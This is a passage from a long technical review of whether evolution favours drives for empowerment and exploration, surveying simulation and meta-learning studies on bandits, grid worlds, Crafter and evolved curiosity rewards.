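Salge and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about biology. The *behavioural* hypothesis is that organisms have evolved to act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. The *evolutionary* hypothesis is that adaptation produces organisms with greater empowerment.

Selection for greater empowerment and selection for a drive to seek it could each occur without the other. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) gives the opposable thumb as an example of an evolved gain in empowerment, because it let people handle many more objects. Thumbs could have spread because they helped with particular tasks, even if no individual ever preferred a situation for the options it offered.

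The behavioural hypothesis could also hold without a general drive for control. An animal might act as if it valued options because it has a built-in reward for them, or because its separate rewards for food, safety and open ground usually lead it to the same places. Salge and colleagues do not claim that organisms compute empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that biological systems measure and optimise it directly. They suggest that empowerment might guide evolution at first and later "crystallize" into specific drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. An animal at the end of that process would have no general drive for control, so this version of the theory is hard to distinguish from one in which selection builds specific drives from the start.

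The argument for the evolutionary hypothesis starts from the fact that processing information uses energy. If no sensor picks up the effects of an action, or no action affects what a sensor picks up, the organism is wasting energy, and selection should remove the waste. For example, fish in permanently dark water tend to lose their eyes. An animal in the dark could still use hearing, and could make it more useful by producing sounds and listening for the echoes.

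This reasoning seems to undervalue sensors for things that an organism can't change. The plant in the seed example can't influence the autumn temperature, yet its lineage grows faster by sensing it. A refinement called contextual empowerment partly solves this problem, because it also counts information about how actions will turn out. Suppose the plant makes only one type of seed each year and later senses whether the seeds survived. Without the temperature cue, either type survives half the time, so the plant's choice makes no difference to what it senses and its empowerment is 0 bits. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits, which matches the information that produced the gain in growth.

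The match is encouraging, but it depends on what the plant senses. A real plant cannot sense whether its seeds survive, so its empowerment over their survival would be zero however useful the cue was. The ability to kill all its seeds also adds as much to the plant's empowerment as the ability to save them does.

### Evolving sensors at a cost

Klyubin and colleagues tested how an agent's sensor evolves under selection for empowerment. The agent lives on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, and the signal weakens with distance. Its sensor has up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around the agent, and reports which point receives the strongest signal. Each sensor's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for every sampling point. An extra point adds a possible reading, but it raises the score only if the agent's own movements can produce that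 reading often enough.

The search began with five random sensors. In each generation, each of the five best sensors produced five offspring, with points added or deleted at random. The researchers ran the search at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, at various distances from the source.

For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were clusters of points that showed roughly where the agent was relative to it. At 12 cells or more, the best sensors were thin arcs that showed only the direction of the source. The researchers had not built this switch into the model.

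Selection constrained the agent's movements much less than its sensor. When the researchers fixed the sensor and evolved the set of available moves, many different sets did equally well. An agent can choose freely among its moves, but it has to take information in whatever form the world provides. The researchers expect selection to constrain real limbs more tightly, because moving them takes energy.

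These experiments used empowerment as the fitness score, so they show which bodies evolve if selection favours empowerment, but not whether selection for survival or offspring favours it.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that research on empowerment is not "yet a conclusive argument" for any of their main hypotheses. As a better test of the evolutionary hypothesis, they propose evolving agents for some other objective, such as finding food, and measuring whether the agents' empowerment rises over the generations. A brief search found no study that had done this.

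The closest work found is Grasso and Bongard's *Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata* (2023). A neural cellular automaton is a grid of simulated cells, each of which uses a small neural network to update itself in response to its neighbours. Selecting for empowerment helped evolution find grids that keep themselves stable. This supports the original suggestion by Klyubin and colleagues that a local measure could speed up evolution by giving it a smoother path. But here too the experimenters selected for empowerment, so the result doesn't show whether empowerment would have risen without that selection.

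The proposed test would also provide little evidence about drives without an addition, because a rise in average empowerment could come entirely from better bodies. To test the behavioural hypothesis, researchers could put the evolved agents in a world without their usual task and see whether they move to places with more options. If the agents do, researchers would still have to look inside them to find out whether a reward for control was responsible.

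### How far ahead to look

An agent that only tries to keep its options open won't give any up to reach a goal. Eating food at the end of a corridor, for example, means giving up some freedom of movement. Salge and colleagues accept that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment. Presumably it wouldn't choose to sleep or sit on eggs either.

Klyubin and colleagues reply that a state with many options is a good place to be before a goal appears. They simulated a cart with a pole hinged to the top. At each step, the controller pushed the cart left or right, choosing the push that led to higher ten-step empowerment, measured by the controller's influence over the angle of the pole. It kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. If the goal turned out to be letting the pole fall to the right, the controller could easily do so, whereas a fallen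 pole is hard to raise. This is a reasonable defence of empowerment as a default, but an animal would still need other rewards to make it stop preparing and eat. Some agents in the Boxes experiment similarly kept both boxes open and went hungry.

An agent's empowerment depends heavily on the number of steps over which it is measured. Over one step, an agent in a tiny room can have as much empowerment as an agent in a field. Over 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, an agent can reach every cell from any starting point, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. A hunting predator loses short-term empowerment as it uses up energy, but a successful hunt raises its long-term empowerment because it will live longer. The same drive can therefore lead the predator to hunt or to rest, depending on the number of steps.

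Klyubin and colleagues think the same principle also covers the pursuit of particular goals if the horizon is long enough. This makes the theory broader but harder to test. If researchers can pick the horizon after seeing what an animal does, they can probably make almost any behaviour look like empowerment maximisation, so a fair test requires them to fix the horizon first.

Short horizons sometimes work better than one would expect. In the maze from the earlier paper, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close, on average, to all other cells, including those more than ten steps away. The short horizon works there because the maze is similar throughout. But an agent whose horizon is too short to reach a movable box gets no indication that the box is there.

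Longer horizons also require much more computation. An agent with five possible actions can take 3,125 different sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten. Until recently, this limited most studies to small worlds, and it cast doubt on whether any animal could use the measure.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, avoid listing action sequences by having the agent learn a repertoire of skills. Each skill specifies how to react to events, so the agent no longer has to commit to its actions in advance. The agent runs a randomly chosen skill, and a classifier predicts which skill it was from the starting state and a later one. The more reliable the classifier is, the more distinguishable futures the agent can bring about from that starting state. The classifier's reliability therefore gives an approximate lower bound on the state's empowerment.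 A second part of the agent is then rewarded for reaching states with high estimated empowerment.

The method was tested in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night when enemies appear. Tools and shelter would help an animal survive, so the result makes empowerment more credible as a stand-in for fitness. It also removes the objection that empowerment can't be estimated in a large world, although the method relied on modern machine learning and is little evidence of what a brain could do.

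Chen and Prokopenko (2024) object in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* that empowerment and similar measures count the benefits of information without explicitly including the energy used to obtain them. The penalty on sampling points in the sensor experiment partly addresses this, but the researchers chose its size arbitrarily. Selection acts on the net benefit, so the option with the most bits may use too much energy to be favoured.

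### Control over what

Empowerment depends on which effects an agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues show this with a box on an open grid. An agent that can push the box and sense where the box is has up to 7.79 bits of five-step empowerment near it, compared with 5.93 bits far away, so it has a reason to approach. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, so it has no reason to approach.

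Defenders regard this as a strength, because an animal's sensors are products of selection and reflect what matters in its way of life. That reply is fair for a simple organism, but animals sense many things that aren't worth controlling, and a drive that treats them all alike could waste a lot of effort.

The Crafter agents illustrate the difficulty. Ji and colleagues measured their empowerment only over the inventory, the list of items an agent carries. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for control over these would benefit from being able to make itself ill. So the impressive behaviour came from a general formula and a human decision about what the agent should control. In nature, selection would have to make that decision. A drive to control one's possessions is also narrower than a drive for control in general, and it looks more like the resource drive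 that empowerment was supposed to explain.

The choice of sensors affects groups too. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, the agents soon all head in the same direction. When each one maximises control over its own heading, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach. Those agents stayed together and aligned. Agents in both models keep their options open, yet the flocks behave very differently, though the models also differ in other ways.

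In another experiment, Shah and colleagues joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon and gave each agent control of one pendulum. Each agent acted to increase its influence over its own pendulum's angle. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright while the tendon restrained the other. If they were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The stronger agent was not rewarded for outranking the other, although an observer might credit it with a drive for rank.

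Nothing evolved in these simulations, so they don't show that selection would favour such agents. They do raise a problem for the evolutionary hypothesis, because a gain in one agent's empowerment can reduce another's. For example, predators that evolve to trap their prey more effectively gain control, while the prey lose it. Within a species, all individuals might evolve to compete harder for control without their average level of control rising.

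### Control without curiosity

To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to know what would happen if it took actions it may never take. Most of the experiments by Klyubin and colleagues relied on a model of the world in which they could return the agent to the same situation and have it try a different action. A young animal has no such model. It could do without one if evolution had supplied simple substitutes, such as a dislike of confinement, but these would again be specific drives.

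An animal without a model of its world has to learn one, and empowerment provides little incentive to learn. Salge and colleagues say they did not design the measure to make agents explore. If an agent knows little about its world but has high empowerment, the theory gives it no reason to find out more, whereas a reward for novelty or learning progress would. They therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Empowerment also makes up for a limitation of curiosity, because a reward for learning stops when there is nothing left to learn, while a reward for control still gives the agent a reason to prefer one familiar place to another.

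If they are right, evidence that selection favours a reward for control would not count against a reward for exploration. An animal with only the control drive might settle in the first open place it came to understand, and would need some other reason to look for a better one.

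## The view that exploration needs no drive

An animal that isn't curious can still have a reason to leave a place it already understands, since there may be more food elsewhere. If it remembers what it finds and lives long enough to use that knowledge, exploring can be worthwhile for the food alone, and selection doesn't need to reward exploration separately.

### A gamble that pays for itself

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The other is either good and always gives 1, or bad and always gives 0, and the chance that it is good is 0.4. Researchers call such problems *bandits*, after slot machines, and each choice a pull.

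With one pull left, the agent should take the certain 0.5, because the gamble is worth only 0.4 on average. With two pulls left, it should gamble. If the unknown option turns out to be good, the agent takes it again and ends with 2. If it turns out to be bad, the agent switches to the certain option and ends with 0.5. On average it gets

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$$

compared with 1.0 for taking the certain option twice. Over ten pulls the averages are 6.7 and 5.

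This calculation includes no bonus for information. The first gamble pays 0.1 less on average than the known option, and is worth making only because the result improves the agent's later choices. The advantage disappears if the unknown option can change between good and bad after every pull, or if the agent forgets the result. A learner that judged each pull only by its immediate payoff would also miss the advantage, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. Natural selection avoids this problem because it acts on the total payoff over an agent's life.

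### Networks that learn how to explore

In 2016, two groups trained agents under roughly these conditions. Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries numbers called activations from one step to the next and can use them as memory. The network's weights determine how it responds to its inputs and memory. Training changes the weights slowly over many tasks, while the activations change at every step.

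In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let a network keep its activations through repeated episodes of one task and cleared them before the next. They trained the weights to maximise total reward over each task's episodes. In a bandit with five options, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward of 1, the trained network averaged a total reward of 78.7 over 100 pulls. Random choice averaged 49.9, and the Gittins index, which mathematicians designed for such problems, averaged 78.3.

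With 50 options and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins index, scoring 438.9 against 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, and it did as well as the index. The network could therefore explore better than it had learned to from reward.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a similar network on two-option bandits and then froze its weights. It could still learn each new bandit through its activations. Networks from the best training runs beat two standard exploration methods, but not the Gittins index. When the researchers stopped giving the network the reward from each pull as an input, it did no better than chance.

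The foraging bird's reward function guided its learning throughout its life. But after training, the network has no reward function guiding its learning, and a payoff is another input that carries evidence about the task. Its way of exploring is part of its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far.

### Removing repetition, memory and foresight

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested this view most directly in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if tasks repeat, the agent can remember earlier episodes, and training credits its actions for rewards in later episodes. They then removed these conditions one at a time.

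Their bandit had three options, each with a fixed chance of giving a reward. After every pull, a new bandit replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so each bandit lasted $n$ pulls on average. The other task was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent received a reward only at the goal, equal to 1 divided by the number of steps it had taken. Each layout lasted $n$ episodes on average, so an agent that found a good route could use it again.

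The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model that the researchers trained further by Q-learning. In Q-learning, the model learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Its memory was a window of recent actions, observations and rewards, measured in tokens, the units of text a language model reads. The scores below are scaled so that random action scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best choices scores 1.

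| Average episodes per task | Memory in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

With plenty of repetition and memory, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. In one Frozen Lake layout, the agents spent about 9% of their steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth onwards. But some agents never found the goal, others found it early by luck and stopped exploring, and the worst spent their time walking into walls.

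Rentschler and Roberts removed credit for later episodes, so each pull of the bandit earned credit only for its own reward. This should have made exploring pointless, but the bandit score hardly changed. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still far above the score for random action.

The researchers suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler draws a random guess about each option's value from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. It tries uncertain options often at first, because its guesses about them vary widely, and less often as it learns. A language model's predictions might vary in a similar way with small details of its input. The agent's choices did become less varied as it gained experience, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

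A simpler explanation for the bandit result may be that this kind of bandit doesn't require much deliberate exploration. Duan and colleagues also tested a purely greedy rule, which always takes the option that looks best and starts by assuming that each one pays half the time. It earned 74.8 in the problem where their network earned 78.7. The rule switches to untried options when the others look worse, as the agent with the small hunger penalty did.

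On either explanation, the agent had no drive to explore, but it also wasn't exploring for later reward, because training never credited its actions with any. Exploration was a side effect of how it estimated immediate payoffs. This supports the claim that exploration needs no drive but weakens the usual explanation for it.

### How far the result reaches

The falling scores show when exploration helps, but not whether an agent that explores has a drive. When a new bandit appears after every pull, no agent can beat guessing, so the score has to fall to about zero whether or not the agent still tries to learn. Even an agent with a strong reward for information would score about zero. The same applies to a bandit agent whose memory is too short to connect a choice with its result.

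The training data are a bigger limitation. Rentschler and Roberts generated all of it by taking actions uniformly at random, so the agent learned from exploration it hadn't done itself. They also filled the agent's memory with random episodes before each test, and they don't specify whether any of these came from the task that followed. If some did, part of the agent's exploration was already done when the test began.

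The agent also began as a language model, and its earlier training on text may have taught it to find patterns in a long record of events. An animal or a newly initialised network would have to acquire that ability in some other way. Q-learning also differs from evolution, because it adjusts predictions for individual actions, whereas selection keeps or discards whole agents. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can explore without a bonus, but weaker evidence that selection would find such a policy from scratch.

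### When reward teaches an agent not to explore

An agent that has to gather its own data can get stuck before it learns that exploration pays. In the two-option problem, gambling first brings 1.1 only if the agent makes perfect use of the result. Suppose it picks the better option on the second pull with probability $q$. Its average total is then

$$0.6 + 0.5q$$

which exceeds the certain total of 1.0 only when $q$ is above 0.8. A beginner that ignores the result and picks at random gets 0.85. Every gamble therefore makes it worse off, and training on total reward pushes it towards the certain option. Once it stops gambling, it gets no more practice at using the results. More pulls help less than one might expect, because even with a hundred of them, the agent has to choose correctly just over 60% of the time before gambling pays.

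Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef in a new kitchen has no reason to look for the ingredients unless it can already cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. An agent can be able to represent the best way to explore and still fail to learn it in a reasonable time.

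The DREAM method trains exploration separately from cooking. During training, each kitchen has a label, and the agent learns to cook using a compressed version of it. The compression keeps facts that affect cooking, such as where the ingredients are, and discards others, such as the colour of the walls. An exploration policy then receives a reward for observations that reveal the facts in the compressed label. This rewards information gain, but only about things that matter for the task.

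DREAM was tested in a grid where coloured buses led to places near possible goals and grey buses led nowhere useful. The destinations changed from task to task. DREAM's agents used their exploration episode to ride the coloured buses, ignored the grey ones, and then took the right bus to the goal. When a map showed the destinations, they went to read it instead. Two of the methods that trained exploration through final reward did no better than an agent that never explored.

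DREAM partly supports the view that exploration needs its own reward. But its exploration reward depends on labels that exist only in training, so it can't act as a drive in a new environment. By then the reward has already shaped the policy, which explores without computing any reward. An outer loop can therefore reward agents for gathering information during training without giving them an internal reward for doing so.

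*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) shows that agents trained only on total reward can easily fail to explore when exploring means giving up immediate reward. One option in its bandit always paid 0.5. The others averaged zero across tasks, but at least one of them was usually better than 0.5. In four of five training runs, Duan and colleagues' method learned to take the certain option every time, earning exactly 50 in 100 pulls. The method explored well when the researchers cut the certain payment to zero, even though this bandit paid strictly less than the original.

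In another test, an agent walked around a dark grid with hidden rewards between −4 and 2, only a third of them positive. Trying a new location was worthwhile only if the agent would return to good locations more than three times. Agents trained on total reward learned to stay almost still. In a maze with similar traps, agents trained with two of the methods learned to spin on the spot, which guaranteed a score of zero.

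HyperX, one of the methods that failed, included a novelty bonus that faded out during training. Its agents moved around more in the dark grid but didn't learn to exploit what they found. A novelty bonus may therefore make an agent explore more without teaching it to use what it discovers.

Norman and Clune had more success by training two policies. One explores and gets credit when its episodes help the other score higher, while the other collects reward. After training, the first policy runs for a fixed number of episodes, and then the second takes over. This method scored 127.7 in the bandit and 2.0 in the dark grid, where the other trained methods scored between −0.2 and 0.2. Neither policy receives a bonus for novelty, though the first has its own objective.

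Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found a similar result earlier in *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient*. They rewarded an exploration policy for how much its data improved another learner. The policy tended to visit new states even though it was not rewarded for novelty, so behaviour that looks like a drive to seek novelty can come from a reward for producing useful data.

An evolving population could fall into the same trap. A mutant that gambles but doesn't yet use the results would leave fewer offspring than one that plays safe, even if a descendant with both abilities would do best. This suggests an argument for drives. If agents already have a learning method that uses whatever they find, as the foraging bird did, a small reward for exploring can help immediately, even if no second skill evolves alongside it. The argument is plausible, but these experiments don't test it, since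 their outer loops trained networks instead of breeding agents with different rewards.

### When selection favours not learning

Selection might also produce agents that neither explore nor learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when it should, using a bandit in which one option always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$ that stays the same throughout a life of $T$ pulls but differs between lives. Across lives, $\mu$ averages −1 and varies with a standard deviation $\sigma_p$, so the unknown option is usually bad. If the agent tries it $n$ times and then settles on whichever option seems better, its expected total is

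$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\;p(\hat\mu > 0)\right]$$

The first term is the average loss from the trial pulls. In the second term, $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after those pulls, and $p(\hat\mu > 0)$ is the chance that the agent adopts the unknown option for the rest of its life.

In the easiest case, one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. With $\sigma_p = 2$, trying the unknown option is worthwhile if the agent's life lasts at least 4 pulls. The minimum rises to 14 pulls with $\sigma_p = 1$ and to 237 with $\sigma_p = 0.5$, because the unknown option is so rarely the better one. If the payoffs vary from pull to pull, the agent needs more trials to estimate $\mu$, so the minimum is higher. In a life shorter than the minimum, the best agent always chooses the option that pays 0.

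Not learning can therefore be best when finding out $\mu$ would take too much of the agent's life, even in a varied world where knowing it would be very useful. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that selection should build in behaviour that works almost everywhere, and behaviour for situations too complicated to learn about in time.

Recurrent networks trained on total reward behaved much as the theory predicted. Some learned to explore, and others always took the certain option, even in lifetimes where the unknown one was better. Near the threshold, the same tasks and training could produce either kind of agent, depending partly on chance. Of 1,000 networks trained under conditions where learning was slightly better in theory, some abandoned exploration altogether and the rest explored to varying degrees.

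The same pattern appeared in a grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, and the two larger ones changed position from one life to the next. Agents with short lives went straight to the small reward. Agents with longer lives searched for the medium one, and those with the longest lives searched for the large one, which was farthest away and hardest to find.

This complicates the earlier case for drives in short-lived agents. The search in the Boxes experiment could change what an agent found rewarding but couldn't give it a fixed routine, so the experiment didn't test drives against routines. In a real outer loop, short lives might favour an instinct over a drive or learned exploration.

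### Information that cannot be used

An agent with a drive and an agent that has learned to explore should behave differently when information can no longer help. In the two-option problem, that point is the last pull. An agent that explores only to improve later choices will take the certain 0.5, while an agent with a built-in reward for information will gamble if it values the information at more than 0.1.

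This is a sharper version of removing the payoff, because the experimenter doesn't have to wait for a learned habit to fade. However, the last pull alone can mislead. A Thompson sampler has no reward for information, but it ignores how many pulls remain, so it still chooses the unknown option on the 40% of last pulls when its randomly drawn estimate favors that option.

Separating the information from the payoff solves this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a Thompson sampler would never read the map in their bus world. It acts as if one guess about the buses were true, and an agent that knew where the buses went would have no need of a map. Suppose reading the map requires a small detour, and the researcher can choose whether the agent will have a chance to use what it learns:

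| Agent | Gambles on the last pull | Reads a useful map | Reads a useless map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to explore for later reward | No | Yes | No |
| Uses Thompson sampling | 40% of the time | No | No |
| Has a strong general reward for information | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent must also be able to tell that the information is useless. Lange and Sprekeler gave their networks a clock, and agents in the grid switched to a nearer, smaller reward when too little time remained to reach the one they had been collecting. But agents trained for one length of life did worse when the researchers changed it. An agent that has always had 50 steps might start by exploring even when it has only five, because that is what it learned to do. A fair test would use situations the agent has met often enough to know when exploring is pointless.

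A narrow drive could also escape detection. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewarded an exploration policy for information about which task it was in. The paper called this "empowerment-driven", although the reward measures what the agent learns about the task rather than what it can control. Late in training, observations in a region of pure noise were still hard to predict (average error 1.312), but the exploration reward there averaged −0.006, so the agent stayed away. An agent with a built-in reward of this kind would ignore useless information, just as a purely instrumental explorer does.

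Passing up useless information is therefore evidence against a general drive, but the agent could still have a narrow one. Seeking useless information is better evidence for a drive, provided the agent has had every chance to learn that the information is useless. This is hard to guarantee for the animals that give up rewards for information they can't use.

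## Whether the drives found are general or fitted to their tasks

Researchers can directly test whether a simulated agent's drive is general by giving the reward that a search selected to a new agent, in a world the search never used, and seeing whether it still helps. Singh and colleagues did not do this with the foraging bird. Several later studies did, and most of them searched a far wider range of rewards than the bird's two weights allowed.

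### A search over curiosity programs

In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) start from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads to experiences that help later. To imitate this process, they searched over short programs that produce an agent's reward. The agents always learned from this reward using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes a neural network's behaviour in small steps towards more reward.

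Each program runs at every step of the agent's life. It takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation after it, applies at most seven operations, and outputs a curiosity reward. The operations include neural networks, stores of recent inputs, and distance measures. A program can also train its networks while the agent acts, and this training serves as its memory.

Random network distillation, a published method that the program language can express, shows how that works. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to copy its output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs, which is small in familiar situations, where the second network has trained on similar inputs, and large in new ones. The program therefore rewards novelty without keeping a list of past situations.

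The programs cannot refer to anything specific to one environment. When a program needs a network to process observations, the system supplies one suited to the environment's input, either images or lists of numbers. The same program can therefore run on a picture of a room or on the joint angles of a robot.

About 52,000 programs remained after the researchers removed duplicates and programs that couldn't work. Scoring a program meant training agents with it, so they tried only 26,000. They used a simple statistical model to predict each program's score from its operations, mostly tried the most promising programs first, and stopped runs that fell well behind the best ones. Based on earlier results, they estimated that this search would find 88% of the top 1% of programs.

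The agents ran for 2,500 steps in a small grid world, and their score was the number of distinct cells they visited. Most programs did poorly, but roughly one in 200 scored clearly higher than the rest.

The winner, FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition), needs only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's latest action from the view that followed it. It then applies the network to the views before and after each step, and the reward is the difference between the two predictions. The reward is small if both views usually follow a forward move, and large if the first usually follows a forward move and the second usually follows a turn. Of the best 16 programs, 13 were variants of FAST, and the other three were versions of a program so complicated that the researchers had trouble working out what it did. As far as they knew, nobody had proposed either idea before.

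FAST made agents explore as well as a novelty bonus would, but it doesn't quite match any of the candidate drives. It doesn't count visits or measure what the agent has learned.

The researchers tested the 2,000 best programs on two unrelated tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up the jointed arm of Acrobot. Each agent had 37,500 steps in the first task and 50,000 in the second. Of the programs that had done clearly well in the grid, more than 90% also did well on each of these tasks. The researchers then tested the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant, for 500,000 steps. The ranges below extend one standard deviation either side of the average score, with two trials for each program.

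| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods designed by people | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

Rewards selected for getting an agent around a small grid also help a robot that has a different body, senses and task, so they count as generic drives by the definition used here.

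### Exploration as the fitness score

In the first search, agents scored by visiting cells, so the search selected directly for exploration. Such a search will end up with rewards for exploring, so the transfer results don't show that selection for success builds in curiosity. The search can show which of these rewards work best and whether they transfer.

The program language also limited what the search could find. Alet and colleagues built it from parts of curiosity methods that people had already designed, so much of what it could express was some kind of curiosity. It left out rewards for learning progress, simple visit counts, and methods in which an agent learns a range of distinguishable skills. The last of these is close to how the Crafter agents estimated their empowerment. The language also had no terms for food, tools or other agents. The search therefore had little chance of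 favoring a drive for control over curiosity, and it could not have found a drive for resources or rank.

Better evidence comes from the reward *combiner*, a second program that merges the curiosity reward $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$. It can also use the agent's age $t$ as a fraction of its lifespan $T$. The researchers searched 2,500 combiners on the spacecraft task, where the score was success at the task. The best one was

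$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\, i_t + (t/T)\, r_t}{1 + i_t}$$

Suppose the curiosity reward is 0.1 and the task reward is 1. At the start of life, the agent receives 0.1, all of it from curiosity. Halfway through, it receives about 0.51. At the end, it receives 0.92, with 0.01 from curiosity and 0.91 from the task.

This score did not reward exploration for its own sake, and a combiner could have used only the task reward. The search instead found the sequence that the hypothesis predicts. This is evidence that selection for results can favour a drive to explore early in life, though it comes from one simple task, one curiosity program and a lifespan known in advance. Comparing the evolved combiner with the best one that ignores curiosity would show how much the drive added.

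The combiner also makes the robot results harder to interpret, because every agent in the table used it. If the curiosity reward is always zero, the formula reduces to $(t/T)\,r_t$, so an agent gets almost none of the task reward early on. None of the weak baselines received the full task reward from the start, so the gap between the first two rows may overstate how much curiosity contributes.

### Evolving the timing of drives

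*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task reward at full strength throughout. Evolution controls only the strength of three added rewards at different ages. *Agency* rewards any change in the agent's position, direction or load. *Novelty* gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a situation the agent has now been in $N$ times. *Reactivity* rewards being close to the goal. Five numbers set the strength of each added reward over training, so every candidate schedule has 15 numbers.

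The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. In the DoorKey puzzle, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In KeyCorridor, it has to find the key in a side room, unlock another door and pick up a ball. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for schedules on each puzzle separately.

On both puzzles, all four algorithms found schedules in which novelty was the strongest of the three drives early in training. This agrees with Alet and colleagues' combiner and, unlike the result of their first search, comes from selection on task success. Later in training, the schedules differed considerably by puzzle and algorithm. The best schedule on DoorKey switched to reactivity in the last third of training, while the other three ended with novelty strongest.

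The benefits are much less clear. On DoorKey, agents averaged between 0.672 and 0.744 with the evolved schedules and 0.668 with the task reward alone. The standard deviations were around 0.1 over ten runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests. On KeyCorridor, only one schedule beat the task reward alone (0.902 against 0.871). Two of the algorithms produced schedules that scored zero in seven of ten runs.

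Those failures probably come from how the search scored its candidates. It trained each schedule once, always with the same random seed, so it could favour a schedule fitted to the accidents of that run as well as to the task. On KeyCorridor, the best score appeared in the first random population, and later generations never improved on it.

This is also one of the few searches in which a reward for exploring competed with a reward for having effects. Novelty's early lead is only weak evidence against the view that selection favours control, because the agency reward is so crude that an agent can collect it at every step by spinning on the spot. A search that included empowerment might give a different result.

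### Curiosity that stops at the goal

Fixed schedules depend on the agent's age, but an agent would do better to stop exploring once it has found what it needs. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) makes the reward depend on the agent's experience. It uses the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues but replaces the hand-written reward with a recurrent neural network that takes the agent's entire history as input. Every agent starts its life with a random policy and learns only from this network's output. The outer loop adjusts the network over many lives to raise the total task reward per life. It calculates which changes would help instead of breeding networks, but as in Darwinian evolution, the agents inherit no learned behaviour.

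In one world, Empty Rooms, a hidden goal stays in the same place for all 200 episodes of a life and moves between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to return there. A visit-count bonus and a prediction-error bonus also encouraged exploration, but continued to do so after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward came to favor novelty without being designed to, because the goal could be anywhere.

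A second world, Random ABC, has three objects whose values stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25, while one that knows the values of A and C and goes to the better one averages about 0.40. The learned reward leads a new agent to try A and C in the first episodes, then return to whichever was better. It penalises going to B, even to explore, because B can't be the best choice.

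The learned reward therefore encourages exploring only things that varied across lives and could matter. It also encourages behavior specific to the task. In a version where the agent needs a key to open any box, the learned reward favors picking up the key, even though the key itself gives no task reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box.

A reward network that could read only the current step did badly in every world, because it couldn't tell which places or objects the agent had already tried. Reward networks also did worse in three of the four worlds when the outer loop optimised reward within single episodes instead of whole lives. A first visit to A often loses points in that episode, but the benefit comes later.

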